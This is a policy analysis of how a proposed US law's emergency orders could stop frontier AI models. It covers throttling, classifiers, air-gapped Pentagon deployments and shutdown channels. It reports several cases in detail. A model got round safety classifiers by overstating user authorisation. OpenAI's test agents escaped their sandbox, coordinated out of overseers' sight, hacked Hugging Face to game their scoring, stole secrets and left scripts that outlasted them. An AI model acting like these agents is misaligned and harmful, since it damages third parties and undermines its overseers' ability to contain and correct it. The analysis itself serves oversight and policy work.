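Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, thinks the June withdrawal went wrong because the government had "nothing between ‘do nothing’ and a shutdown felt around the world". This is mostly fair as a criticism of the law. Export controls came with no list of milder steps, although Commerce later improvised one by letting named organisations have Mythos 5 back. But Lieu is wrong about the engineering, because milder measures were technically possible. Fable 5 already used an older model to answer requests on sensitive subjects, and the dispute ended with another milder measure, the new classifier.

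H.R. 9917 would give DHS a list of such measures, but it might not have helped in June, since the flaw in Fable's safeguards was probably not a covered incident. The bill requires an emergency order to be proportionate, but the Secretary does not have to try a milder measure first, even though Lieu describes the bill as "graduated by design", with restrictions first and a shutdown only if nothing less is enough. A note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, goes further than Lieu and describes orders as available only after a developer's own controls fail. The bill sets no such condition, so DHS could still issue an order if a model caused $100 million of damage and its developer had already contained it.

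The draft calls its list a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, used the same term for the steps a developer can take when a released model turns out to be dangerous. It adapted the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents and sorted the measures into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often people use the model, restrictions on capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the list and added that the measures depend on continuous logging and on thresholds for using them. No public source seems to link the 2023 paper to the bill, but the term is unusual enough that whoever drafted the bill had probably come across it.

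The draft leaves out a useful part of O'Brien and colleagues' paper, a process for authorising a model's return, with testing that ideally involves outsiders. The draft gives an emergency order no end date and sets no test that a repaired model must pass, so a company that has fixed the problem would have to persuade the Secretary to lift the order, or go to court.

The table lists the draft's measures short of a full shutdown. The speeds are estimates for a company that has already prepared the controls.

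| Measure | What the operator changes | Likely speed | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower inference rate | Caps on tokens or requests at the gateway | Minutes | Harm that grows with the number of actions | Acts that take a few calls |
| Restricted user access | List of blocked or approved accounts | Minutes, once the list exists | Misuse by outsiders | Harm through approved accounts |
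| Less hardware | Number of loaded copies in the scheduler | Minutes | Total use of the model | Agents that still get a place |
| Disabled capability | A tool setting or a classifier | Minutes for an existing control, weeks for a precise new classifier | One kind of misuse | Jailbreaks |
| Suspension | Gateway refuses all requests for the model | Minutes | All new customer use | Internal use; commands already launched |
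| Backup or earlier version | Gateway or customer's software sends requests to another model | Minutes if everyone has prepared | Disruption to users | Flaws that both models share |

Suspension in this sense is what Anthropic did in June. Because copies of the model can stay loaded, the company can restart quickly.

### Slowing a model down

To lower the inference rate, an operator caps the tokens or requests that each account gets per minute, or delays every reply. If the operator cuts a model to a tenth of its normal speed, a four-hour agent task that starts at midnight takes 40 hours. When staff arrive at 9 a.m., the agent is less than a quarter of the way through, whereas at full speed it would have finished at 4 a.m. This assumes that the agent spends all its time waiting for the model. If it would normally spend half of the four hours running tests on its own machine, which the operator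 cannot slow, the task takes 22 hours.

The extra time is useful when harm grows with the volume of activity. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012. If losses were proportional to the number of trades, the same software running at a tenth of the speed would have lost about $44 million in that time.

Throttling does little against an act that takes only a few calls. Lieu writes that in April an AI agent deleted a software company's entire production database. If such a deletion takes three calls of ten seconds each, throttling the model to a tenth of its speed stretches it from thirty seconds to five minutes, and an engineer who gets an alert may still be logging in when the data is deleted. A cap on each account also fails against a user with several accounts. If the task splits into ten equal parts, ten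 accounts at a tenth of the speed can finish it as quickly as one account at full speed.

If the operator instead takes away hardware, the scheduler keeps fewer copies of the model loaded, but each remaining copy runs roughly as fast as before. An agent with access to one of those copies therefore continues at close to full speed while others wait in a queue. If the model was using half its capacity when the order arrived, halving the hardware might have no noticeable effect. When demand exceeds the remaining capacity, the gateway needs a rule for which requests go first, or an ambulance dispatcher could wait behind less urgent users. Customers' software also tends to resend requests that time out, which makes the queue longer. An order to "halve" a model's inference should therefore specify whether it means speed per user, total output or the number of chips.

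### Blocking one capability in Fable 5

An operator can switch off capabilities that depend on a feature the developer runs, such as web search, in minutes. Tools on a customer's own computers are harder to disable. The developer can refuse requests that declare a tool, but a customer can instead describe the tool in ordinary words and write software that acts on the model's reply.

No switch turns off a skill like writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. In Fable 5, Anthropic left the skill in the model and screened for requests that would use it. Classifiers looked for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model through distillation. When a classifier detected one, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions.

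Some users were affected far more than the average suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable fell back to Opus on roughly 8% of the tasks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, mostly for science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. So a biologist lost most of what was new in Fable, while most other people would hardly have noticed the classifiers.

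The classifiers also held up well against people trying to get past them. Participants in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. An outside partner tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests. These results don't show how many harmful requests get through in ordinary use. To measure that, Anthropic would have to recognise the requests its classifiers missed.

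A company can tighten an existing classifier much faster than it can build a new one. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The prohibited class includes ransomware, and the high-risk class includes penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. Fable's classifiers are meant to block both classes, and they also block many low-risk requests as a safety margin. If DHS ordered Anthropic to disable Fable's offensive cyber skills, engineers could widen that margin, probably within hours, but Fable would then refuse more harmless requests.

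A precise block on a new subject takes longer to build. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts, preparing training data and retraining it. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. In an emergency, DHS would first get a broad block, which would also cut off people with harmless questions on the same subject.

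Interventions can fall without the classifiers becoming more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for Fable 5.1, the model's successor, but part of that fall comes from a decision to let people use it to find software flaws.

Sending a request to an older model also helps only if that model is worse at the dangerous task. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the software flaws in Amazon's report too, so sending it those requests would have achieved little unless its own safeguards blocked them.

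Classifiers are a weaker defence when the model itself tries to get around them. Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with some in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Even so, that rate could mean up to a thousand cases in ten million completions, and a company that has disabled a capability for safety reasons would want to know about each one.

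### Why a company cannot simply delete the capability

Deleting the skill from the weights would be more secure, since a jailbreak can't recover a skill that the model no longer has. But no separate part of the weights holds the skill. Training adjusts the same weights for many skills at once, and debugging ordinary code requires much of what a model needs to find a security flaw. The skills that Fable's classifiers block remain in the weights it shares with Mythos 5, and Mythos 5's customers can use them.

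A skill may also have no obvious source in the training data. Anthropic tested Mythos-class models on predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. It had not explicitly trained them for the task, but they outperformed sophisticated models dedicated to proteins. An engineer could not remove this skill just by finding the training data on viral shells and reversing its effects. Removing the general knowledge of biology behind the skill would also damage the model's medical answers.

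Unlearning is the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model. O'Brien and colleagues list several methods, including further training and concept erasure, which tries to remove the model's internal representation of an idea. They point out that one common method, training on human feedback, only steers a model away from dangerous outputs and does not remove the ability to produce them. The distinction still matters three years later because a model trained only to avoid dangerous outputs can often regain the skill with a little more training. No frontier developer seems to have shown that it can remove a dangerous skill from a finished model on demand without damaging its other abilities. Anthropic's willingness to annoy customers with broad classifiers suggests that unlearning doesn't yet work well enough, but this evidence is weak because Anthropic also wanted to keep the skills for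 Mythos.

Even a reliable method of removing a capability would be too slow for an emergency order. Engineers would have to retrain the model, check that the capability was gone and test whether the retraining had broken anything else. A company could do this work in advance and keep a less dangerous version ready, but it would then be switching to a backup model rather than deleting a capability on demand.

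### Suspending accounts and patterns of use

A company can suspend an account quickly once it knows which one to suspend. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method Anthropic uses to find misuse. After each reply, Claude follows a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation, name the kind of harm and score its priority for human review. On Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

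That is accurate enough for choosing which conversations to review, but not for suspending users automatically. Suppose a million users have one conversation each, and 1,000 of those conversations are harmful. The method would flag 780 of the harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Suspending every flagged account would cut off about thirteen innocent users for each guilty one. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for severe measures. The company could therefore slow all the flagged accounts for an hour while staff read the worst conversations. This is probably the best use of throttling, because it gives staff time to review conversations without slowing everyone else.

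Someone planning an attack might hide their pattern of use by mapping a network from one account, studying a piece of software from another and writing a harmless-looking script from a third. People already split their use this way for distillation, often across thousands of fake accounts, according to Anthropic. A company can link such accounts by comparing payment details, network addresses, timing and wording, but it needs records to compare. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30 days of data retention for all traffic, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests.

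Customers disliked the retention rule, and Anthropic began to relax it with Fable 5.1. Eligible businesses can use the model with no data retention until a new system is ready. That system will store each customer's data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, and by default the customer will carry out any human review. Anthropic says the system will still detect misuse, but matching a pattern across hundreds of separate data stores seems harder than matching it in one. If DHS asked Anthropic to suspend a pattern of use, the company might have to rely on its customers to help confirm whose use fitted it.

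When people reach the model through another company's app, the developer may be unable to block one user without suspending the app's key, which would cut off thousands of users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest identity checks and agreements to share data, which the developer would need to set up before an emergency.

Sometimes it is easier to remove the feature that a pattern of misuse depends on. With Fable 5.1, new accounts on Anthropic's API cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the transcript of Claude's reasoning, which distillers had done to extract that reasoning. Anthropic did not have to identify any distillers to block this, but older accounts can still do it until the company releases later models.

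### Backups, hospitals and security teams

In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request automatically moves to an older or less capable model. Customers who use the programming interface have to set this up themselves. If they haven't, a blocked request to Opus 5 or 5.5 returns status code 200 and a reason for stopping, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. On the web, that code normally means success, so a hospital's software that checks only for error codes might treat the blocked request as finished and file an incomplete note.

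How much a customer loses by switching to an older model depends on the task. In Anthropic's published comparison, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% on a coding test called CursorBench, and Opus 5 scored 70.0%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. Many programmers could work with the weaker model for a week without much trouble, but a research group might have to stop. The developer should have enough hardware for the switch, since the chips that ran the suspended model can run the older one.

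An earlier version may also share the fault. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical incidents, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. The company shuts it down and refuses to replace it with any earlier model until it has checked the earlier models for the same behaviour. A customer whose only backup is another model from the same developer would then have no backup. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises companies to keep a redundant system that can switch to an alternate model immediately. For a hospital or a power company, the backup should probably be another developer's model or a procedure that staff can carry out without AI.

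The harm a sudden suspension would do today is hard to judge. Anthropic developed its new data system with more than 100 customers in fields including healthcare, telecoms and the public sector, so such organisations use its models. That doesn't establish that patients would suffer if the models stopped. Past withdrawals offer little evidence because they came so soon after release. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, and Fable 5 was three days old when it was withdrawn in June. Developers regularly retire old models and customers cope, but those customers usually get months of notice. O'Brien and colleagues expect the problem to grow as more people adopt a model for more sensitive work, and warn that a shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries.

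Security teams have the strongest case for an exemption. Mythos 5 went to defenders because it was better than other models at finding flaws, and an emergency order might arrive during an AI-driven attack, when they need it most. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy companies, who retain access when others lose it. This works well when the danger comes from misuse by other customers, but when it comes from the model itself, the exemption keeps a faulty model running in the most sensitive places. In the hijacking scenario, exempt customers keep getting unrelated replies to about 15% of their requests until the security team shuts the model down completely. In another scenario, the company grants no exemptions because attackers could break into the exempt accounts.

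The choice is easier for a customer that has prepared a backup, and contracts are the obvious place to require one. Bhargava told TechTarget that some companies already ask vendors for a way to stop AI products that misbehave in their systems. The same contracts could specify what takes over, how quickly, and how often the two sides test it. The draft does not require hospitals or utilities to make such arrangements. The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure for the general rule but not for emergency orders, and the developer's notice could reach users after the model has stopped.

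## Closed models on customers' own systems: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 in June because the model ran on Anthropic's own machines and those of its cloud partners. But an intelligence agency cannot send secrets to a company's public servers, and a bank may want to keep its data in its own building. For such customers, developers also supply closed models, whose weights they do not publish, that run on systems the developers cannot reach.

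The developer gives the weights, and the software that runs them, to the customer or a contractor, whose engineers check the files, move them onto the isolated network and load them into accelerators. The model can then run without the developer, because inference requires only the weights, the chips and the user's request. The customer or contractor runs the scheduler and the gateway and keeps the logs.

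Some of these systems are more isolated than others. In a separate government cloud, a cloud company's staff may run the machines, so someone outside the agency can stop the model. A classified network may accept files only through guarded transfer points. An air-gapped system has no outside connection, so someone carries new files in on a disk.

Google sells this kind of deployment. Its Gemini models can run on Google Distributed Cloud, which consists of servers and software in the customer's own data centre. One edition works with no connection to Google or the internet. Whoever operates those servers can switch the model off. Google decides which new versions to supply, but it cannot remotely send a stop command to the disconnected edition.

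### Whether Anthropic could switch off Claude

The most detailed public evidence on a developer's control over such copies comes from a lawsuit. Since March 2025, the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. It gets the models through Anthropic's partners. The department uses Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal*.

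In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk.

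Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, made the technical case in a four-page memo, writing that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the department's use of Claude. Part of his evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports in the court record that identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive had already told the department that the company did not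 object to the use.

Three days later, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, answered in his own declaration that "Anthropic does not have the access required to disable the technology," as quoted in AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). The company made the same point about classified networks in a 96-page filing in April, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026).

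The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, gives the fullest account of how this works. Anthropic's part ends when it provides the model to the department or a main contractor. It cannot see the department's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The two disputed restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. A deployed model does not change by itself. To alter it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before they replace the old one.

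The government never rebutted this. In his next declaration, on 24 March, Michael dropped the claim about shutting Claude off mid-operation and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summary judgment stage, government lawyers had written that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". The court concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" any such access. The evidence came from an Anthropic executive with an obvious interest in the answer, and no outside expert seems to have inspected the systems. But the Pentagon and its contractors run those systems and had a strong reason to produce a counterexample, so their failure to do so is fairly convincing evidence that Anthropic lacks this access.

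### Control through the next version

The district court in California set the designation aside. A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The California court applied a law that requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, whereas the law before the D.C. Circuit covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the person's motive does not matter.

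The appeals court did not find a remote switch either. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic denied having one, the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as finding a reasonable fear that Anthropic might redesign Claude to block work the department considers authorised.

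Restrictions trained into a model do stay in place when its weights are copied to a customer's system. The D.C. Circuit noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A developer can therefore limit in advance what a model will do on a customer's system. This doesn't help with an emergency order, because the developer cannot add a restriction to a copy it has already delivered.

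In theory, a developer could train a model to stop working when it reads a secret phrase. That would be a poor kill switch, since somebody would still have to get the phrase to the model, and the chips would keep running after the model stopped doing useful work. It would also be the kind of hidden backdoor the Pentagon feared. The district court in California pointed out that many software vendors could hide unwanted functions in an update, and that nothing in the record explained why the department's tests would fail to catch them. The comparison with other vendors is fair, but I would not rely much on tests to find a well-hidden trigger in a model's weights, since testers who did not know the phrase could easily miss it.

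On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. Its outcome would probably depend on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Karen Henderson, in her dissent, limited the word to subversive and deceptive acts.

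### What the bill would ask of Anthropic here

H.R. 9917 would require a company to be able to stop inference of its covered technology. The draft does not limit this to inference on the company's own machines, and it has no exemption for military or classified systems. Read literally, the bill would require Anthropic to build the remote control that the Pentagon accused it of having. On a narrower reading, a company would have to stop only the inference that it or its hosting partners run, so the bill would not cover the isolated copies.

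The definitions don't settle the matter. Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, a covered entity offers its technology through a programming interface, a hosted service "or other similar mechanism". Giving a contractor the weights on a disk is arguably not a similar mechanism. Anthropic would still be covered because of its hosted business, but a company that sold only isolated copies might not be. A contractor that runs Claude for the Pentagon could itself be a covered entity if it met the revenue test. The Pentagon would not be covered, because it earns nothing from Claude. The bill would therefore place no duty to stop the model on the organisation best placed to do it.

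A call to the department and its contractor would probably satisfy the draft's requirement to notify operators. Anthropic cannot see individual users on a classified network, but the draft requires notice only "to the extent practicable". Confirming that the model has stopped is harder. Anthropic would have to relay what the customer told it, and DHS would then have to check this through an inspection or through logs that belong to another department and may be classified. The draft also requires Anthropic to preserve telemetry, but the company has never held any for these systems.

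Anthropic might not learn of an incident, since it cannot read the prompts or the risk scores. Yet deaths on the scale that the draft counts as an incident are easier to imagine in a military operation than in an office. DHS could learn of the incident from the Pentagon, but the draft does not require DHS to ask, or to consult the Secretary of Defense before issuing an order that might interrupt a military operation.

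CISA could fix some of this by rule. When it updates the definitions, it must consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available", which lets it treat isolated copies separately. It probably should, because a company facing large daily fines needs to know whether it must control machines it cannot reach.

### A remote channel, an expiring licence or a contract

If the duty does cover these copies, a developer has three main ways to meet it. The times below are estimates.

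| Method | Time until the model stops | On an air-gapped system | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote disabling channel | Seconds or minutes | Does not work | An attacker or the vendor can stop a working model |
| Licence that expires unless renewed | Up to the full licence period | Works if someone carries in renewals | A missed or withheld renewal stops a working model |
| Customer's contractual duty to switch off | Minutes to hours if the customer has prepared | Works | The developer and DHS depend on the customer's honesty |

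To create a remote channel, the developer adds a small program to the software that runs the model. The program waits for a stop command and checks its digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the program stops the model and blocks a restart. Some secure networks use a one-way link that lets data in but not out. A stop command could get through, but the confirmation the bill requires could not come back.

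Like a single control over every cloud, the channel would attract attackers, who could stop every connected copy by stealing the key. An enemy would want to do that during a war. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers got into the network that the satellite company Viasat used to manage its customers' modems and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of them. A program that can only stop the model, and cannot read data or install software, would limit the damage to an outage. Requiring signatures from both the vendor and the customer would prevent either from using the channel alone, though the customer could then veto a shutdown.

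The Pentagon worried about vendor misuse from the start, and a developer that built a remote shutdown channel to comply with H.R. 9917 might lose its military business. Under the law in the Washington case, a supply chain risk includes the risk that any person may manipulate a product's operation to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A shutdown channel seems to fit that definition even if the vendor promises to use it only on a lawful order. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the product was necessary, and it might decide that it wasn't if another department controlled the switch.

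An expiring licence needs no permanent connection. The developer issues a signed file with an end date, and the software stops running the model after that date unless it receives a new file. To shut the model down, the developer stops issuing renewals. With a 30-day licence, an order that arrives at a random moment takes effect after 15 days on average and 30 at worst. In 15 days, the thousand misbehaving agents in the earlier example would issue about 130 million commands. A one-day licence would cut the delay to a day at most, but on an air-gapped system somebody would have to carry in a new file every day. The developer could also license a number of tokens instead of a number of days, so that a model in heavy use would stop sooner.

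A customer who controls the machine can try to set its clock back or remove the check from the software. The developer can make this harder by encrypting the weights and keeping the key in a protected part of the processor, which releases the key only if the licence is valid. That would stop most companies, but perhaps not a military with its own engineers and plenty of time.

The main danger of a licence that needs renewing is that it can stop a model when nothing is wrong with it, for example if war cuts a base off from its supplier. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software accidentally cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British network O2. A vendor can also withhold a renewal to win a dispute. If Claude Gov had run on 30-day licences in February, Anthropic could have let the licence lapse by the end of March, well within the six months that Hegseth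 allowed for the transition. In fact, Anthropic's chief executive repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude.

A contractual duty doesn't give the developer a new way into the customer's network, but a willing customer can act fast. On the day of Trump's order, the Office of Personnel Management announced that it had blocked access to Claude, and by the end of the following week the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems. The district court in California later held such orders unlawful, but the agencies' responses are still useful evidence of how fast a customer can act. These agencies cut off their own users, which is easier than proving that no copy of a model is still loaded.

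The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. It could have ended the processes on its servers in minutes, but it needed time to replace Claude. ASIS International cites an estimate that this would take at least three months, because operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into models and check that the replacements worked. An emergency shutdown would leave no time for this, so the Pentagon would need a backup ready.

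For a classified network, the contract seems the best of the three. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, objects to a vendor "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A clause requiring the Pentagon itself to switch Claude off on DHS's orders would leave the decision with the government. The clause should name the officer on duty, set a time limit, require regular drills and list every stored copy of the model, including backups. Inspectors with security clearances could then check the list. If the Pentagon refused to comply, neither Anthropic nor DHS could do much, but the President could order the Pentagon to stop using the model, as he did in February.

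Private customers have no such superior. A bank that runs a closed model for its own staff does not offer it to third parties, so DHS could not send the bank an emergency order under the draft. The order would go to the developer, which would need a contract requiring the bank to comply, or a technical control if the bank refused. A licence that renews itself every few hours would be practical because a bank's servers usually have an internet connection. The bank would need a backup in case the renewal service failed.

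## Stopping models used inside the company: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An AI company has more control over the models it runs for its own research than over copies it supplies to customers. It chooses the models' tasks, its staff can access the machines, and it can end a run without interrupting any customer's service. OpenAI had all these advantages in July 2026, but it still took more than eleven days to stop a test whose agents had reached the internet, because its staff did not notice that the agents were online.

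The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no route to the internet. But agents could fetch software from a package service inside OpenAI's research network, and they found ways to use that service to contact each other and then the outside world.

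Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and transcripts on behalf of the evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass off a fake solution as a real one. They expected an automated grader to check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI was not using one.

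### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. It shows that the company had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, and one more soon after.

| Date | What people at OpenAI had noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Reports no halt |
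| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The package service had failed, and an intruder had administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Staff had fixed the flaw behind the June intrusion | Resumed cyber evaluations |
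| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |

The decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue is the hardest to defend, although it's easy to see how the staff reached it, since agents in a hacking test are expected to hack. The tool had detected an agent looking for ways into OpenAI's own research network instead of its assigned target. The responders had identified the right evaluation and roughly understood what its agents were doing, including that they were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other machines.

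OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the message board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. Responders had described such a board nine days earlier, and another team had seen one in May. Without that information, the leaders treated the July compromise as a software flaw to repair, and cyber evaluations resumed two days later.

The repair did not last long. The first of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 00:06 agents had reached a public website. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet route were open. When the company rebuilt the package service, it erased the old messages, but the model kept what it had learned, and agents soon found a new way to leave each other notes.

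On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. Early on 11 July agents used credentials like these to extract confidential data, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems. Less than 13 hours after gaining control of one program, they had administrator access in several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

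Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the attack, by locking out the remaining agents on 13 July. Three days later it announced that an autonomous agent had broken in, but it did not know whose. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

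An emergency order under H.R. 9917 has to go to a particular company. Between 16 and 20 July, DHS could have known that an AI agent had attacked a major platform and still have had no one to send an order to.

### Stopping the test and stopping the model

The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. One agent completed its assigned task three minutes before responders began stopping runs. OpenAI's summary dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but its detailed timeline puts the first stops on the afternoon of 19 July.

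Some of those secrets belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. These agents had some of the access they would have needed to try to lock out their operators, a scenario the Washington Examiner op-ed treated as science fiction. OpenAI reports no attempt to obstruct the shutdown, but a company should still keep its stop controls, and the accounts that operate them, on systems that its agents cannot reach.

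OpenAI stopped the test much more quickly than it stopped the model. By 20 July it had blocked ExploitGym from launching, so no scheduler or researcher could start a new run, but the research model was still in use for other work. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using that family of models and locked away the weights. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and inference of the research model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint, a version of the weights saved during training, which staff had missed because it had little traffic.

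This comes much closer to a full shutdown than Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 did, since OpenAI ended inference and kept the weights in restricted storage. OpenAI took the last checkpoint offline ten days after the alert, even though only a small number of its staff had ever used the model. If OpenAI had confirmed to DHS on 23 July that the whole family was offline, it would have been wrong. An auditor would have struggled to catch the mistake without a complete list of checkpoints, which OpenAI itself apparently lacked.

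An order about Fable 5 would have needed to identify only one set of weights. But a research model may have dozens of checkpoints and several descendants, and researchers can run any of them. An order about OpenAI's research model would have had to cover the whole family and define which models belong to it.

OpenAI's first urgent task on 19 July was to end every run of one test, whichever model it used. The bill's wording also fits this task awkwardly, because it would require a company to be able to stop a model. The closest capability in the bill is suspending a "use pattern". An evaluation could perhaps count as one, though the drafters were probably thinking of customers.

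### What continues after a run ends

The evidence suggests that the agents' inference stayed on machines OpenAI controlled, though OpenAI does not state this outright. The agents sent commands to Hugging Face's systems from runs inside OpenAI's research environment. Neither investigation describes an agent copying a model's weights or running a model anywhere else.

An unexplained event during the attack supports this. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some external process killed the runs, because the agents had not been discussing their budgets running out. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, though probably in part because the agents had found nothing useful about the scoring. Still, none of the coordinators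 carried on from somewhere else after their runs ended.

So OpenAI could have ended the agents' activity at any time by ending their runs, in the sense that no agent would have made another decision. Many of the things they had set up would have remained:

- Accounts. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The account from 19 July survived until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after responders began stopping runs.
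- Programs on other companies' machines. Agents had installed a script on Hugging Face's systems that kept checking for new commands. With the agents gone it would have received none, but somebody at Hugging Face still had to find and remove it.
- Scripts meant to outlive their authors. Some agents left behind small programs that reported to the message board when the scoring process ran, which happened only after the agent had finished.
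- Stolen data. Agents had copied credentials and private files to public sites, where anyone who found them could have made copies.
- A tampered software image. Agents had substituted their own version for a trusted one in the package service. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run loaded it, but one could have done so long after the agents stopped.

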